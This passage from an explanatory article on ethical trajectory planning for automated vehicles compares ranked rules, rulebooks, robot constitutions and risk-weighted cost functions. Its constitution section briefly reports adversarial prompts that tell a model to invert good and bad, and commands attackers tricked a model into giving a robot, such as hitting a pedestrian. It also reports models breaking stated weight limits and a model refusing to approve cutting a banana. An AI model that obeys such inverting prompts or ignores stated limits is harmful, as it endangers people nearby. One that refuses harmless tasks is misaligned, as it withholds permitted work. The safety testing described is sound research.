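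The ranking then depends on weights, as it did for Speedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a path gets a penalty of 1,000 for every centimetre it cuts into a pedestrian's space and 10 for every centimetre it cuts into a car's. One centimetre of the pedestrian's space then counts as much as a metre of the car's. To make the ranking strict, designers would need a ratio larger than any trade-off that could arise on the road, which would bring back some of the numerical problems they were trying to avoid.

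Gerdes and Thornton considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth rule. They decided that it works better as a cost, because drivers already weigh traffic laws against other aims, for example when they cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. In a simulation, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. If the lane edges are hard constraints, the car stops and cannot continue, which adds to the obstruction for everyone behind. If they are soft constraints, the car passes on the left where the road markings permit overtaking and nothing is coming. It can use the shoulder where the left is too dangerous.

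The Stanford group developed the approach further in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), by Thornton, Pan and colleagues. Their model predictive controller predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and searches for the steering commands with the lowest penalty. It carries out the first command, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Avoiding obstacles is a constraint, while straying from the path and steering abruptly add to the penalty.

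The costs can also depend on what the vehicle is used for. In the 2016 chapter, Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, while an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians and other vehicles.

### Ranked rules behind a cyclist

None of the three driving rules mentions probability, which is a problem in the earlier example, where the car can wait behind the cyclist, pass narrowly or pass wide. If the planner checks only whether its predicted path runs into anyone, all three manoeuvres may comply. The planner then chooses among them by their costs, and the ranking doesn't affect how the car divides risk. For the rules to matter in ordinary driving, "should not hit" has to mean something like "should keep the chance of hitting as low as possible".

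Read that way, the ranking is far too strict. The chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.1 per million if the car waits, 0.5 if it passes wide and 4 if it passes narrowly. Waiting does best on the first rule, so nothing else affects the choice. The delay in the example was half a minute, but the car would also wait half an hour, because it will never overtake if doing so adds any danger to the cyclist.

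The same logic that makes the car too cautious around cyclists can also make it reckless. Suppose the planner is now comparing crossing the centre line in front of the oncoming car with passing slowly within its own lane. The harms are still 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.3 for the one person in each car, and the figures are again per million manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the oncoming car | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to each car's occupant | Total risk |
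|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 30 | 60.25 |
| Pass slowly in lane | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The planner crosses the line because 0.5 is less than 0.6. The total risk is about 200 times what it would have been if the car had stayed in its lane. The car adds 60 to the risk of the people in the two cars to reduce the cyclist's risk by 0.05. Probably no one would defend that choice, even the cyclist who benefits from it.

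A threshold fixes this case. If the first rule is satisfied whenever the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 1 per million, both manoeuvres satisfy it, and the second rule then keeps the car in its lane. In the original example, adding a threshold for the oncoming car could also let the planner overtake. If that threshold is 5 per million, the wide pass satisfies both rules, with a risk of 0.5 per million for the cyclist and 2 per million for the oncoming car, so the planner overtakes to save half a minute. If the threshold is 1 per million, the planner waits. Whether the oncoming driver bears the extra risk therefore depends on a threshold that the ranking does not justify.

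Thresholds also let a small difference in risk change the planner's choice. If crossing the line gave the cyclist a chance of 0.99 and passing slowly gave 1.01, only crossing the line would satisfy the first rule, and the planner would go back to accepting 100 collisions with the oncoming car. Below the threshold, the first rule does not protect the cyclist, because it treats a chance of 0.9 the same as a chance of 0.01.

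Another repair is a tolerance band, which treats two chances as tied when they are close, say within 0.2 per million. It gives the sensible answer for 0.5 and 0.6. With three options it can break down:

| Distance from the cyclist | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.5 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 20 |
| Near | 0.8 | 10 |

The far and middle passes tie on risk to the cyclist, so the middle pass wins because it is safer for the oncoming car. The near pass beats the middle pass for the same reason. But the far and near passes differ by 0.3 in risk to the cyclist, which is outside the band, so the far pass beats the near one. A planner that compared the passes two at a time could therefore cycle through them forever without settling on one.

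Designers can stop the circling by measuring every option against the one that is best for the cyclist. The far pass is best, the middle pass is within 0.2 of it and the near pass is not, so the planner chooses the middle pass. If a traffic island makes the far pass impossible, the planner's choice changes even though it was not going to use that pass. The middle pass becomes the new standard, the near pass is within 0.2 of it, and the planner chooses the near pass, which brings the car closer to the cyclist.

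In both repairs, somebody has chosen a trade-off between the cyclist and the oncoming driver without stating it explicitly. Any gain for the driver outweighs any loss to the cyclist inside the band, but no gain is large enough to do so outside it. A cost function at least expresses the trade-off as an explicit number, even when it combines several moral principles.

### Objections to the laws, and a defence of ranking

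The First Law's clause about inaction forbids a robot to let people come to harm by failing to act. Every journey puts the passenger at some risk, so a car that followed this clause should refuse to carry anyone, and arguably should block other people's cars as well. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing to rescue people from doses of radiation that are reasonably safe for humans, so their makers delete the clause. Gerdes and Thornton also dropped it. Deleting it removes the duty to interfere, but the rest of the law still forbids driving if any chance of injuring somebody counts as a breach.

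Asimov's laws also offer no guidance when somebody must be hurt, since the First Law forbids every option equally. In "Liar!", a robot that will hurt people whether it speaks or keeps quiet suffers a mental collapse. *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), by the legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney, examines the equivalent on the road, where software chooses what a car will hit when it cannot avoid a crash. The driving rules do better than Asimov's here because they settle a choice between a cyclist and a car. But if the choice is between two cyclists and the car would hit each of them equally hard, the lower rules break the tie, and damage to a fence could determine which cyclist gets hurt.

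Another objection is that the laws assume a robot can foresee harm. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective notices that a robot can break the First Law without knowing it, and he rewords the law to cover only harm the robot knows about. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, argue that the laws assume a robot understands enough to make moral decisions. They propose replacement laws that put much of the responsibility on people. The first bans deploying a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. The collision rules require less understanding than a rule about harm, but they still depend on predicting where the cyclist will be in two seconds.

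The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson rejected the laws as a basis for machine ethics in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2008). She starts from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey because orders outrank its own survival. Anderson is partly concerned with how people may treat robots, but the scene also illustrates a general weakness of strict rankings. A trivial reason overrides a grave one whenever it belongs to a higher rule, just as a tiny gain for the cyclist overrode a large danger to two people in cars.

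The best defence of ranked rules is that people can inspect them. A cyclist can read the three driving rules in a few seconds and know which collision the car will try hardest to avoid. A regulator can say before a test what the car should do. Nobody has to agree on how many wrecked cars are as bad as one broken leg. Gerdes and Thornton hoped that expressing ethical principles and goals such as mobility as costs and constraints would let programmers, regulators and road users discuss priorities openly, and a short list of rules is easier to discuss than a page of weights.

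This is a strong argument for crashes that the car can clearly predict. It is weaker for the small risks of ordinary driving, because nobody can estimate them precisely. If the software estimated the cyclist's risk from the car crossing the line at 0.7 in a million instead of 0.5, the planner would keep the car in its lane. That error of 0.2 in a million would decide whether two people in cars faced a serious danger or none. People watching the car would struggle to predict its next move, even though the rules would be easy to read.

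### Rulebooks

Designers can rank some rules above others and leave some pairs unranked, which mathematicians call a partial order. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described such a method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook gives a possible course of events a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it scores better.

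Suppose a rulebook puts the rules against hitting the cyclist and hitting the oncoming car above a rule against delay, but doesn't rank those two against each other. Crossing the line is better for the cyclist, while passing slowly is better for the people in the cars. The rulebook therefore ranks neither manoeuvre above the other, so it no longer recommends the absurd one, but it doesn't recommend the sensible one either. The car still has to do something, so its designers need to add a ranking, a threshold or a weight to settle the choice. In the original example, the rulebook still makes the car wait behind the cyclist indefinitely, because waiting is safest for everyone and delay ranks below safety.

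The main gain is in building and revising the rules. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve the priorities already in it, so a company could begin with a few rankings that almost everybody accepts and add others to suit a country's laws or local driving customs. An unranked pair of rules also shows where the designers have not made a moral decision, whereas in a single list they have to put one rule above the other even if they have no reason for the order.

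### Written constitutions for robots

Other researchers have gone back to rules in ordinary language. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program that. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) to show how much has changed with language models. A developer can now put written rules at the start of a model's instructions and use the model to check whether a proposed action breaks them. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *AutoRT* (2024), a system in which language models proposed tasks for a group of robots. They wrote a "robot constitution" by hand, with rules inspired by Asimov's at the top and bans on tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

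A handwritten list cannot cover every danger in a kitchen or a street, so Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had a model write the rules. They took pictures of homes and offices recorded by robots and people, and used an image generator to add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then described good and bad actions in each scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. Other software merged the rules into constitutions of different lengths. An "auto-amending" step searched for situations where a rule gave the wrong result and rewrote the rule to allow for them. Applied to Asimov's First Law, it found the case of a surgeon, who has to injure a patient to help them, and softened the absolute ban into a duty to minimise harm.

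To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of test situations drawn from edited images, US hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. Nearly all of its almost three million instructions are for training. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, with 1,140 human labels. The score, which the researchers call alignment, is the share of cases in which the model's verdict on an instruction matches the human one. In an "adversary" version, the prompt also tells the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. All the scores below come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

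| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The averages overstate how useful constitutions are in normal operation. Without an adversary, Asimov's laws improve on having no constitution by only 1.5 percentage points, and the best generated text adds another 2.6. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because a model without one has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable. That judgment is vaguer than deciding whether the instruction breaks a written rule, and easier for the adversary to invert.

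Amending improved many of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse. "Minimise harm" is probably the better principle for a surgeon, and for a car that has to divide small risks. But it leaves more to the model's judgement, and a model told to reverse good and bad can exploit that. The best constitution avoids this problem by being very specific, but it runs to nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this is too long for people to read and analyse and slow for a robot to process. It therefore lacks the main advantage of Asimov's laws, which is that anyone can check them.

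Specific rules also misfire. In a live demonstration, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that rules need to be combined with common sense, and they warn that their constitutions are for research only.

One test used seven commands that attackers had tricked a model into giving a self-driving robot, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. A second model checked each command against a constitution. It caught five of the seven with a four-law version of Asimov's rules and all seven with an amended version. It also caught all seven without any constitution when it had to reason step by step and was reminded that the situation was real. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have caught all seven. The test measured whether a model can detect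 an outrageous command, which is much easier than deciding how much room to give a cyclist.

A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tested whether models can recognise physical danger and respect written limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) assembled 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images each paired with a constraint. The leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios about 92% of the time on average. They did worse at predicting how an action would change the danger, with a top score of 74%, and worse still at recognising danger on video.

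The image test measured whether models obeyed stated rules. A typical prompt stated that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kg and asked the model to point to the objects it could safely pick up. Depending on the model, the answers broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model may therefore break a rule in plain English even when the rule is short and the model has just read it. In the video test, models estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates differed from the human answers by 0.75 seconds on average, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about ten metres.

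Those models are now a year old, and Google DeepMind has moved on to testing models that direct a robot's other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests from the software that moves the robot, whether it predicts if a task is possible, and whether it asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's newest reasoning model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it stops a humanoid robot when somebody comes near and restarts it once the area is clear.

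The simplest ranked rule is to stop whenever a person is near. It suits a robot tidying a room, but a car that obeyed it could not drive down a street with people on the pavement. Most situations in these benchmarks have a safe answer, such as refusing, stopping or asking for help. When a car is beside a cyclist, though, its planner often has to choose who will bear a little more risk. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the new model for safety-critical work such as transportation.

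## Weighing risks with a cost function

Under a strict ranking, a tiny gain for a cyclist could outweigh a serious danger to two people in cars. A cost function avoids this by adding risks together, so that a large risk counts for more than a small one whoever bears it. But somebody has to choose how much weight to give each risk and how much to give a delay.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, a group in Munich, published one of the most detailed planners of this kind in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The planner is designed to divide risk fairly among everyone on the road, in line with the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, and they released its code. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains more of how it works.

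### From possible paths to each person's risk

The planner first generates many possible paths for the next two seconds. It varies how far to one side the car ends up and how fast it is going at that point, and joins each combination to the car's current position with a smooth curve. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner must predict where other road users will be. A neural network takes as input up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The collision probability is the share of that spread that falls within the space the car would occupy at that moment.

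This covers only uncertainty about how people will move, not the chance that the sensors have misplaced or missed a cyclist. The predictions may also be less accurate than they appear. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network in their own planner and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments of each prediction. They replaced those predictions with an assumption of constant speed and turning rate.

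The harm of a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road user A, colliding with B, the planner calculates

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The square root gives the difference in speed, 32 km/h. Because the cyclist is much lighter, the cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

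The second formula is an S-shaped curve that turns Δv into a harm H between 0 and 1. The Munich group fitted the constants c₀ and c₁ to American crash records, separately for people protected by a vehicle and people who are not. The constant c_area accounts for which side of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or worse on a medical severity scale, which Geisslinger uses as a stand-in for harm. A crash that is almost certain to injure somebody seriously scores close to 1 whether or not it would kill them. The group did not want to rule on whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

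The cost function leaves out property damage, age and sex. The planner can't detect how many people are in a car, so it treats a full car the same as one with only a driver. The people Krügel and Uhl surveyed, however, gave fuller cars more room.

The planner multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for each moment, then takes the highest value in the two seconds as that person's risk, regardless of how long the danger lasts. Two seconds is also short for overtaking. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, close about 56 metres in two seconds. A planner deciding whether to pull out would therefore calculate almost no risk from an oncoming car 100 metres away, even though the cars would meet in under four seconds. Geisslinger tried longer horizons and found that they took more computing time without significantly improving the planning.

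### A limit on acceptable risk

Before it compares costs, the planner sorts the paths into four groups. Some are physically impossible, some would end in a predicted collision, some exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the rest are valid. The planner always chooses from the best group that has a path in it. It compares valid paths on risk, travel time and comfort together, but if there are none, it compares paths on risk alone.

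Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that has to stay behind some cyclists if overtaking them would be too risky. They don't say how high the limit should be. They suggest the present safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand considerably more safety from automated vehicles.

In the earlier cyclist example, the limit determines which manoeuvres are allowed. The highest risk to any one person is 0.05 per million manoeuvres for waiting, 0.6 for the wide pass and 2 for the narrow pass. A limit of 1 per million for each person rules out only the narrow pass. A limit of 0.5 also rules out the wide pass, so the car has to wait. At 0.01 no manoeuvre is valid, and the planner waits because waiting carries the least risk.

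This limit works much like the thresholds that made the ranked rules workable, and choosing it is just as arbitrary. Here, though, the planner still compares risks below the limit.

### Total risk, equality and the worst-off

Among the valid paths, three terms in the cost function determine how the planner divides risk. (A fourth, for responsibility, comes later.) With R for each person's risk and n for the number of road users, they are:

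J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

J_E = the sum of |R_i − R_j| over every pair of road users / the number of pairs

J_M = (the greatest harm that anyone could suffer)^γ

What the Munich group calls the Bayes principle keeps the average risk low, and therefore the total. The two Google patents that Goodall discusses, on viewing a traffic light and on lane position, use only this kind of reasoning. As he describes them, they don't account for whether the same people repeatedly end up worse off.

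The equality term measures how unevenly a path divides the risk. The worst-off term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to whoever would be worst off. The term measures the worst injury a path could cause, however unlikely.

Applied to the cyclist example, with risks per million manoeuvres, the terms come out as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Equality term | Greatest possible harm | Average risk plus equality term |
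|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Pass narrowly | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.5 | 2.000 |
| Pass wide | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0.717 |

The equality term heavily penalizes the narrow pass because the cyclist bears all the risk. The wide pass is only about a quarter better than the narrow one on average risk alone, but almost two-thirds better with the equality term. This seems to match what most people would find unfair about squeezing past a cyclist.

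The worst-off term doesn't help choose between the three manoeuvres, because the car could hit the cyclist in each of them, with a harm of 0.5. The term doesn't account for probability, although a collision is 40 times as likely in the narrow pass as when waiting. If it used the greatest individual risk instead, its values would be 0.05, 2 and 0.6, and it would protect the person in most danger. Geisslinger deliberately separates harm from probability, because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk figure.

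When the harms differ, the worst-off term can dominate the cost function. Harms are much larger numbers than risks, so the exponent γ shrinks them to a similar size. A γ of roughly 20 reduces a harm of 0.5 to about one in a million, but it reduces a harm of 0.6 only to about 37 in a million. A slightly worse possible injury would outweigh every difference in the table, even if it was far less likely. These figures are only an illustration, as Geisslinger set γ by experiment.

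### The price of waiting

The planner waits if it counts only risk, but it may overtake if it also counts lost time. With the terms weighted equally at 1, the wide pass has a cost 0.667 higher than waiting but saves 30 seconds. The planner therefore overtakes if each second of delay adds more than about 0.022 to the cost. Without the equality term, this threshold would be about 0.016, so the term slightly favours waiting here.

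The official American values mentioned earlier, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of travel, suggest a possible defensible price for time. The wide pass adds 1.4 per million to the total risk. If a harm of 1 counts as a death, avoiding that added risk is worth about $13, while the half-minute saved by passing is worth 11 cents. A planner that simply added risks and used those values would wait behind the cyclist for most of an hour before overtaking. The risks in the example are invented and may be much too high, but on any road the price of time can matter more than all the fairness terms.

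Averaging also lets people who are in no danger affect the decision to overtake. Suppose the car detects ten pedestrians on the pavement whom none of the manoeuvres would endanger. The average is now over 13 people rather than three, so all the risk terms shrink while the delay term stays the same. The weight on delay at which the planner overtakes falls from 0.022 a second to about 0.010, so the car is more likely to pull out even though nobody's danger has changed. The Munich group divided by the number of people to keep the terms in the same range on busy and empty streets. This worked, but it made the trade-off between danger and delay depend on how many people the car detects.

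### When equality favours more danger

Making someone worse off can improve a term that rewards equality, even when no one benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the narrow pass, the cyclist has a risk of 2 and the two car occupants have none. Suppose another path raised both car occupants' risk to 2 and left the cyclist's unchanged. The average would rise from 0.667 to 2, but the equality term would fall from 1.333 to zero. With equal weights, both paths have a total cost of 2. With a weight of 1.1 on equality, the narrow pass has a total cost of about 2.13 and the other path stays at 2, so the planner would choose the path that endangers two more people and helps no one.

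The wide pass gives an even worse result, without a heavier weight on equality. The cyclist has the lowest risk, at 0.25, while the car occupants are at 0.6. Suppose the car could pass closer to the cyclist, raising the cyclist's risk to 0.6 without making anyone else safer. The average would rise to 0.6 and the equality term would fall to zero, so the total cost would drop from 0.717 to 0.6, and a planner with equal weights would choose the closer pass.

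If one person is safer than everyone else, raising that person's risk by a small amount x adds x/n to the average risk and takes 2x/n off the equality term. Average risk therefore needs at least twice the weight of equality, or the planner can lower its cost by endangering whoever is safest. The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their test fail this condition. It is less clear how often a road would offer a path that endangers one person without helping anyone else, since moving towards a cyclist usually makes somebody else safer.

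Geisslinger acknowledges the general problem in his thesis, where he describes a choice between certain, maximal harm to two people and a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them. Software that followed only the equality principle would choose the first option, because that option treats both people alike. He sensibly concludes that equality should be combined with other principles, but this solves the problem only if the equality weight is low enough.

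### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The fourth term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for it. Each road user gets a responsibility value r from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Breaking a traffic rule raises it. The planner works out which areas a road user could legally reach in the next moments, and if a collision could happen only outside them, that person is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small value however well they drive, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The full formula is

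J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

J_R = r₁ · R₁ + r₂ · R₂ + … + r_n · R_n

In the arXiv copy of Geisslinger and colleagues' paper, the formula for J_Risk ends with J_B instead of J_R. Taken literally, it would add total risk and then subtract it again. This is a misprint, because the text beside the formula describes the responsibility term, and their July 2022 preprint has J_R in that place.

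A less obvious problem is that, in both versions, J_B and J_R can together reward the car for endangering a person at fault. The group say that giving responsibility the same weight as total risk prevents this, but J_B divides the risks by the number of road users and J_R does not. Suppose the cyclist in the narrow pass has a responsibility value of 0.5. The average risk is 0.667 and the deduction is half of 2, which is 1, so the two terms add up to −0.333 and reward the planner for endangering the cyclist. With three road users, this happens whenever the value is above one-third, and with ten, whenever it is above one-tenth.

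In the thesis, Geisslinger warns of "substantial danger" in this part of the design and divides the responsibility term by the number of road users as well. The deduction then comes to 0.333, and the cyclist's risk still counts, at half its normal weight. Without this correction, the car would steer towards a careless cyclist rather than just give the cyclist's risk less weight.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to later research to decide how much each offence should count towards the responsibility values. They accept that sensors can't tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for their life.

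### Weights from a survey

The article doesn't recommend any weights for the fairness terms. To find some weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey of nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two people. In one option of a sample question, the first person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second is safe. In the other, the first person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second has a 20% chance of a harm of 1. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so the answer shows whether somebody cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst injury.

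Among the 247 participants left after excluding those who had clicked through too fast, the average weights were about 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off and 12% for equality. Total risk has more than four times the weight of equality, so a planner with these weights avoids the trap in the wide pass. For about 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles cover much of what these people cared about.

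The survey is weaker evidence for the particular numbers. Four in five participants were men, most were in their twenties or thirties, and most were German. Their weights also varied widely, so few of them may have wanted the average. The questions used probabilities such as 20% or 80%, not the one-in-a-million risks of passing a cyclist. The survey also compared harms directly, whereas the planner first raises them to the power γ, so a weight of 35% for the worst-off doesn't mean the same thing in both.

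The participants also did not influence how the planner weighs time. Geisslinger found the weights for keeping up speed and for overall risk by experiment while setting up the planner. In the cyclist example, those weights determine whether the car waits.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for such comparisons. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, and researchers made others by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally, the selfish one minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and the standard one ignored risk.

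Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the group looked at the 100 highest for each. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish planner. It exposed other people to much less, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them. These road users still bore more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

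The thesis repeats the comparison with the survey weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions. "Other road users" includes vulnerable ones.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | Other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
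| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Considering risk at all brings the biggest improvement. Even the selfish planner causes little more than half the harm of the standard one, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit.

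Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cuts harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. The group describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, but harm to the automated vehicle rises by only 0.51. Subtracting the figures for vulnerable road users from those for all other road users shows that harm to people in other vehicles rises by 1.07. The planner therefore protected cyclists and pedestrians partly by shifting risk to people in other vehicles, just as the wide pass shifts risk to the oncoming driver.

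The extra principles also seem to achieve very little. A planner that minimises only total risk does slightly better than the combined planner for its own vehicle, for other road users as a group, and for everyone overall. It does slightly worse for vulnerable road users, but the difference of 0.08 is too small to rely on because the simulations produced few accidents. A planner that uses only the equality principle protects vulnerable road users best, but it causes a third more total harm than the combined planner.

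The simulation can't show how much harm any of these planners would cause on a real road. The hand-made scenarios are so hard that the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in another. The simulated people follow fixed paths and never react, so another vehicle may slowly drive into the back of a car that any human driver would have noticed. For that reason, the group didn't test responsibility, the most contentious part of the cost function.

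Geisslinger also found that the planners' paths were hard to tell apart in any single scenario, and that the differences became visible only when he added up the results of many. A passenger or an examiner could hardly tell from watching whether the car favored its own occupants. To find out, someone would have to read the weights or collect data from a very large number of journeys.

### Principles that pull apart

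Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published an objection to the Munich planner, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, within months of the planner's appearance in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

The principles can conflict, as examples in Geisslinger's thesis show. In one, the choice is between certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people and a 50% chance of a harm of 1 for each. The worst-off principle favours the certain injuries, while total risk and equality favour the gamble. Geisslinger argues from such cases that the principles should be combined, because each goes wrong on its own. A weighted sum always gives an answer, but it doesn't justify the particular weight given to each principle.

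The objection about context is harder to answer. Rawls proposed his priority for the worst-off as a way to judge the basic institutions of a society, under which people live their whole lives. The person who could suffer the worst injury in the next two seconds may be better off than everyone else on the street in every other respect. Citing Rawls therefore does little to justify the term, though this doesn't make the term useless. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on crash dilemmas. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue in it that the public has to decide whom to save.

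In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) weigh people's claims to safety instead of adding their risks together. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a claim not to be hurt, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

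In one example, a car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a pedestrian under 18 or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. Under the risk-averse altruism profile, the car protects whoever has the highest valence unless its own passengers face severe injury. Under the threshold egoism profile, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces severe injury.

| Profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
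|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, each profile does the opposite of what its name suggests. The altruistic car runs the child over because hitting the wall would now severely injure its passengers, and the egoistic car hits the wall because the child's injuries would now be severe. A buyer who chose "altruism" would probably not expect that. As with the ranked rules, the cause is a threshold at which one person's safety stops counting.

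Evans and colleagues present their work as a "what if" study and don't recommend these settings. They point out that ranking people by age would conflict with the report of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which forbids distinctions based on personal features. Their theory is of little use for ordinary driving, because it applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. A car behind the cyclist can wait, so a separate planner with goals such as efficiency would make the decision.

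### Risk from each person's viewpoint

The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues built in Eindhoven also deals with everyday risk but estimates it differently. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A collision may hurt one much more than the other, or one may be less able to predict what the other will do, like a driver who can't see a car passing through the blind spot.

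The Munich planner's harm formula assigns separate harms to a cyclist and a driver, based on mass, speed and protection. But the planner accounts only for its own uncertainty about other people, not for their uncertainty about the car. The claim that it ignores differences in both harm and uncertainty is therefore only half right.

For each other road user, the Eindhoven planner estimates the risk of a collision from the automated vehicle's viewpoint and from that person's. Its egoistic setting minimises the risk from the car's viewpoint, its altruistic setting minimises the risk from everyone else's, and its collective setting minimises the average of the two. Another part of the cost function keeps the car near its planned route and speed.

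At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars let that vehicle pass first. When the collective car had to merge, it sped up and took a narrow gap if the others could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. Such a planner should leave more room or wait longer behind a cyclist who hasn't looked round, as a considerate driver might.

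In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting raised the automated vehicle's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting. It lowered the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. At the T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car was only slightly slower on the collective setting, covering about 1% less distance than on the egoistic one.

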